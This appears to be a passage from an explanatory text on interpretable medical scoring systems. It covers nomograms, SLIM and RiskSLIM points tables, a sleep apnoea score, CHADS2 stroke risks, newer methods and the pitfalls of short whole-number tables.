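1. Draw a line for each feature over its range. Its length is proportional to the coefficient times the range, and the longest line runs from 0 to 100 points.
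2. If a coefficient is negative, reverse the line, so that the highest value gets 0 points.
3. Add a scale for the total points and, below it, a matching scale of probabilities.

To use it, one finds the patient's value on each line, reads off the points, adds them up and looks up the total. The tumour rule gives these figures:

| Feature | Range | Points available | Patient's points |
|---|---|---|---|
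| Size (mm²) | 0 to 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Shape | 0 to 10 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Growth (%) | 0 to 30 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | | 163.3 | 46.7 |

The threshold is 33.3 points. Apart from a factor of 100, these are the same numbers as in the GLC-L plot with rescaled features. A reader can see that size can contribute twice as much as growth, which is not obvious from the coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5. But the length of a line still depends on the range.

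The probability scale lets readers convert a score to a probability without calculating the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. If the tumour rule's score minus its threshold were the log-odds of cancer, the scale would show 10% at 26.0 points, 50% at 33.3, 90% at 40.7 and 99% at 48.7. Because these marks are spaced unevenly to match the curve, readers can look up the conversion that most respondents in the JPMorgan survey could not do in their heads. The survey tested only coefficients, so it does not show how much a nomogram would have helped.

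Cancer specialists use nomograms to estimate risks such as a prostate tumour returning after surgery, and intensive-care units use points tables to estimate the risk of death. This suggests that many doctors will act on a weighted sum of different kinds of measurements, at least if the total corresponds to a known risk. Widespread use is not evidence that doctors understand the scales or that patients do better because of them.

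### Training a classifier to be read

Ustun and Rudin argued in 2014 that interpretability depends partly on whether people will use a model, which varies between fields. They wanted few features, because people can keep only about seven things in mind, and small whole-number coefficients, which make features easier to compare. They also wanted the coefficients' signs to agree with what experts believe. They cite a warning that people find familiar facts easier to understand, although a statement such as "Rhinoceroses can fly" is clear even though nobody would believe it.

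People have used such scores, including a 1928 model for predicting parole violations, for nearly a century, but have mostly built them informally. A panel of experts agreed on the points for CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. The creators of SAPS II, an intensive-care score, multiplied the coefficients of a logistic regression by 10 and rounded them. Rounding can remove features that matter in combination. For example, a coefficient of 0.4 rounds to 0, even if three features with that coefficient together outweigh one with a coefficient of 1.

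Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, search for the best whole numbers directly. Their method, SLIM, minimises

share of training cases misclassified + C₀ × number of features used + ε × sum of the points' absolute values

where every coefficient is a whole number, usually from −10 to 10. The constant C₀ has a simple meaning: it is the most accuracy the method will give up to remove a feature. At 0.01, a feature stays only if it improves training accuracy by at least one percentage point. The constant ε is tiny and only breaks ties, so that the method prefers 1 and 1 to 2 and 2 when both make the same decisions. Users can add strict conditions, such as at most five features, a positive sign for a known risk factor or a limit on false alarms.

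With 33 features there are more than 10⁴³ possible points tables, so no computer can try them all. SLIM uses an integer programming solver, which splits the tables into groups and calculates a limit on how good any table in a group could be. If that limit is worse than the best table found so far, the solver discards the whole group. Once no remaining group could contain a better table, the solver has proved that the best one found is optimal.

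Ustun and Rudin also prove that restricting points to whole numbers need not reduce accuracy on the training data if the points can be large enough. The required size grows as the closest case gets nearer to the boundary. With nine features on a scale from 1 to 10, a case 0.1 from the boundary could require points up to about 450. The theorem therefore doesn't cover points limited to between −10 and 10, and the evidence for those comes from experiments.

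### A points table for sleep apnoea

With the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital, Ustun and Rudin trained a SLIM model to detect obstructive sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. They had records of 1,922 patients, 77% of whom had the condition. The doctors wanted at most five features, signs that matched medical knowledge and false alarms for no more than 20% of healthy patients. The result is a short table, which predicts apnoea if the total exceeds 1:

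| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index 30 or over | 2 |
| Body mass index 40 or over | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A 45-year-old man with a body mass index of 32 and normal blood pressure scores 2, so the model predicts apnoea. A woman with the same values scores −4, so the model predicts no apnoea.

The doctors also put the model into words. They say a man has apnoea if he is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman has it if her body mass index is at least 40 and she is also either 60 or over or hypertensive. This matches the table for men but not for women. For example, a woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so the table predicts apnoea, but the verbal rule does not. The correct rule for women is simpler and requires at least two of age 60 or over, hypertension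 and a body mass index of at least 40.

This slip is strong evidence that short whole-number scores can be hard to read. The people who built and commissioned the model had only five small numbers to interpret, and they still misdescribed its decisions for some women. The threshold makes the points misleading. For men, a body mass index of 30 has half as many points as hypertension but just as much influence, because either is enough alone. For women, a body mass index between 30 and 39 never changes the decision.

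### Accuracy compared with logistic regression

The table compares SLIM with three penalised logistic regressions on apnoea patients held back from training.

| Method | Coefficients | Apnoea cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 5 | 61.4% | 20.9% |
| Ridge | 30 | 66.0% | 20.6% |
| Elastic net | 3 | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| Lasso | 3 | 29.3% | 8.6% |

The share of cases found was about five percentage points lower with five whole-number coefficients than with 30 decimal ones. The lasso and elastic net needed at least eight coefficients to find as many cases as SLIM. They also required trying many more settings. Fewer than 5% of the 39,000 settings tried for the lasso met the doctors' conditions, while SLIM needed only one setting. But SLIM guaranteed the limit on false alarms only for the training data, and the false alarm rate was slightly above 20% on new patients.

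None of these models is good enough to rule out apnoea. Among patients like these, about 62% of those with a negative result from the SLIM table would have apnoea. A reader could add up the points correctly and still not learn this from the table.

Ustun and Rudin also compared the methods on public datasets. The table gives the error rate on held-out cases for four of these datasets, with the number of coefficients in brackets.

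| Dataset | SLIM | Lasso | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 3.4% (2) | 3.4% (9) | 3.4% (9) |
| Bankruptcy | 0.8% (3) | 0.0% (3) | 0.4% (6) |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.0% (7) | 0.0% (21) | 1.7% (113) |
| Spam | 6.3% (34) | 10.0% (28) | 26.3% (57) |

On the first three datasets, SLIM's tables are about as accurate as logistic regression and usually much shorter. Its lead on spam is less convincing, because ridge's error of 26.3% suggests that all the penalties tried for it were too strong. With a weak enough penalty, ridge and the lasso both approach ordinary logistic regression. SLIM also used 34 coefficients for spam, far more than the seven or so items people can keep in mind. Each training run took at most ten minutes, and the solver proved SLIM's tables optimal on four of the eight datasets.

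An even simpler format gives every condition one point, so the prediction depends only on how many are true. For breast cancer, Ustun and Rudin obtained a checklist of eight conditions, such as a score of at least 3 for uniformity of cell size, with an error rate of 4.8%. The printed heading gives the prediction as benign if at least five are true, which must be the wrong way round because high values in this dataset indicate cancer. An advantage of rules in medical terms is that a pathologist would probably notice such a mistake immediately.

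### From points to risks

SLIM gives only a yes or a no. Most scores in medicine, criminal justice and lending estimate a risk, so that users can choose their own threshold. CHADS₂ is an example for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two for an earlier stroke or a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain. A second table converts the total into a risk of stroke:

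| Total points | Risk of stroke |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 12.5% |
| 6 | 18.2% |

An 80-year-old with hypertension has 2 points and a risk of 4.0%. An earlier stroke would raise the total to 4 and the risk to 8.5%. For someone who already has 4 points, the same two points raise the risk from 8.5% to 18.2%. The change in risk depends on the starting total, as in any logistic model, but the reader can look it up instead of calculating it.

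*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, which learns risk scores from data. It replaces the error rate in SLIM's formula with the loss that logistic regression minimises, and keeps SLIM's whole-number points and its penalty on the number of features. If the solver proves that a table is the best possible and it still predicts badly, the requirements were too strict for those data, and a better search would not have helped.

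That quantity is a curve, which integer solvers handle badly, so the method approximates it with straight lines and adds more lines as it searches. An older algorithm of this kind has to solve the approximate problem again after each new line. On an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 features, it stalled in the 86th round and had found only a poor score after six hours. The new algorithm adds lines during a single search. It found a good score in nine minutes and the best one in just under four hours.

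RiskSLIM's whole-number points allow only coarse steps in risk. Each point adds one unit of log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the only possible risks from 50% upwards are 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and so on. A CHADS₂ point multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, which is a smaller step than RiskSLIM can produce.

### Newer methods

*FasterRisk* (2022) builds models one feature at a time instead of running an exact search. It collects a varied pool of models with few features and rounds their coefficients to whole numbers, with a proven limit on how much the rounding can worsen the fit. Doctors can then choose the table that makes most sense to them. The pool also shows that several tables with different features can fit the data about equally well.

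Later methods change what the search optimises. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a method by Molero-Río and D'Ambrosio (2024) that chooses the points and the cut-offs, such as "60 or over", together. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* (2026) extends RiskSLIM by limiting the number of questions a user has to answer and directly optimising how well the score ranks cases by risk. This method predicted better than those it was compared with on three of four datasets.

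Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise the usefulness of the decisions, measured by *net benefit*. This measure counts the cases found and subtracts the false alarms, which are weighted according to the risk at which a doctor would act. For a doctor who treats at a risk of 10%, a false alarm counts a ninth as much as a case found. Chi and Birbil maximise net benefit over a range of these thresholds, which suits a score meant for doctors who act at different levels of risk.

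*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) objects that RiskSLIM and FasterRisk often still produce negative points or items worth more than one point. Such tables take more effort to use at the bedside than a checklist with one point per item. The apnoea table is an example, with items worth 4, 2 and −6 points.

### Old faults in short tables

Yes/no cut-offs largely solve the problem of units. Giving the cut-off for age as 720 months instead of 60 years leaves its 4 points unchanged. But the score jumps at the cut-off, so an otherwise healthy man goes from 0 points to 4 on his 60th birthday, and the prediction changes too.

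If a table keeps numeric features, restricting coefficients to whole numbers can make the dependence on units worse. Multiplying the tumour rule by 10 gives 3 × size + 4 × shape + 5 × growth > 100, which SLIM could find. If size were measured in cm², its coefficient would have to be 300, far outside the range from −10 to 10. Ustun and Rudin's 2014 framework can allow larger coefficients with two significant digits, up to 9,900, for features of very different magnitudes.

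The whole-number version of the tumour rule is no more meaningful than the original. A total only becomes meaningful with a table of risks like the one for CHADS₂. Users would also benefit from seeing each feature's points alongside how often it decides the outcome, since the points alone did not show that hypertension and a body mass index of 30 had equal influence in men.

Correlated features are as much of a problem as before, because a short table, like the lasso, keeps one of several near-copies and leaves out the rest. Forcing signs to match expert opinion removes coefficients that look wrong, but it can also remove a useful suppressor. In the blood pressure example, if a doctor insisted that age must not lower the score, the method would have to drop age and could no longer separate the four people.

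Sign conditions would have caught the negative weight on asthma in the pneumonia model, but only if somebody had thought of asthma beforehand. Even a feature whose weight has the expected sign is not necessarily a cause. Hypertension has points in the apnoea table because it helped to predict which patients at one sleep laboratory had apnoea, and this doesn't show that lowering a patient's blood pressure would treat the apnoea.
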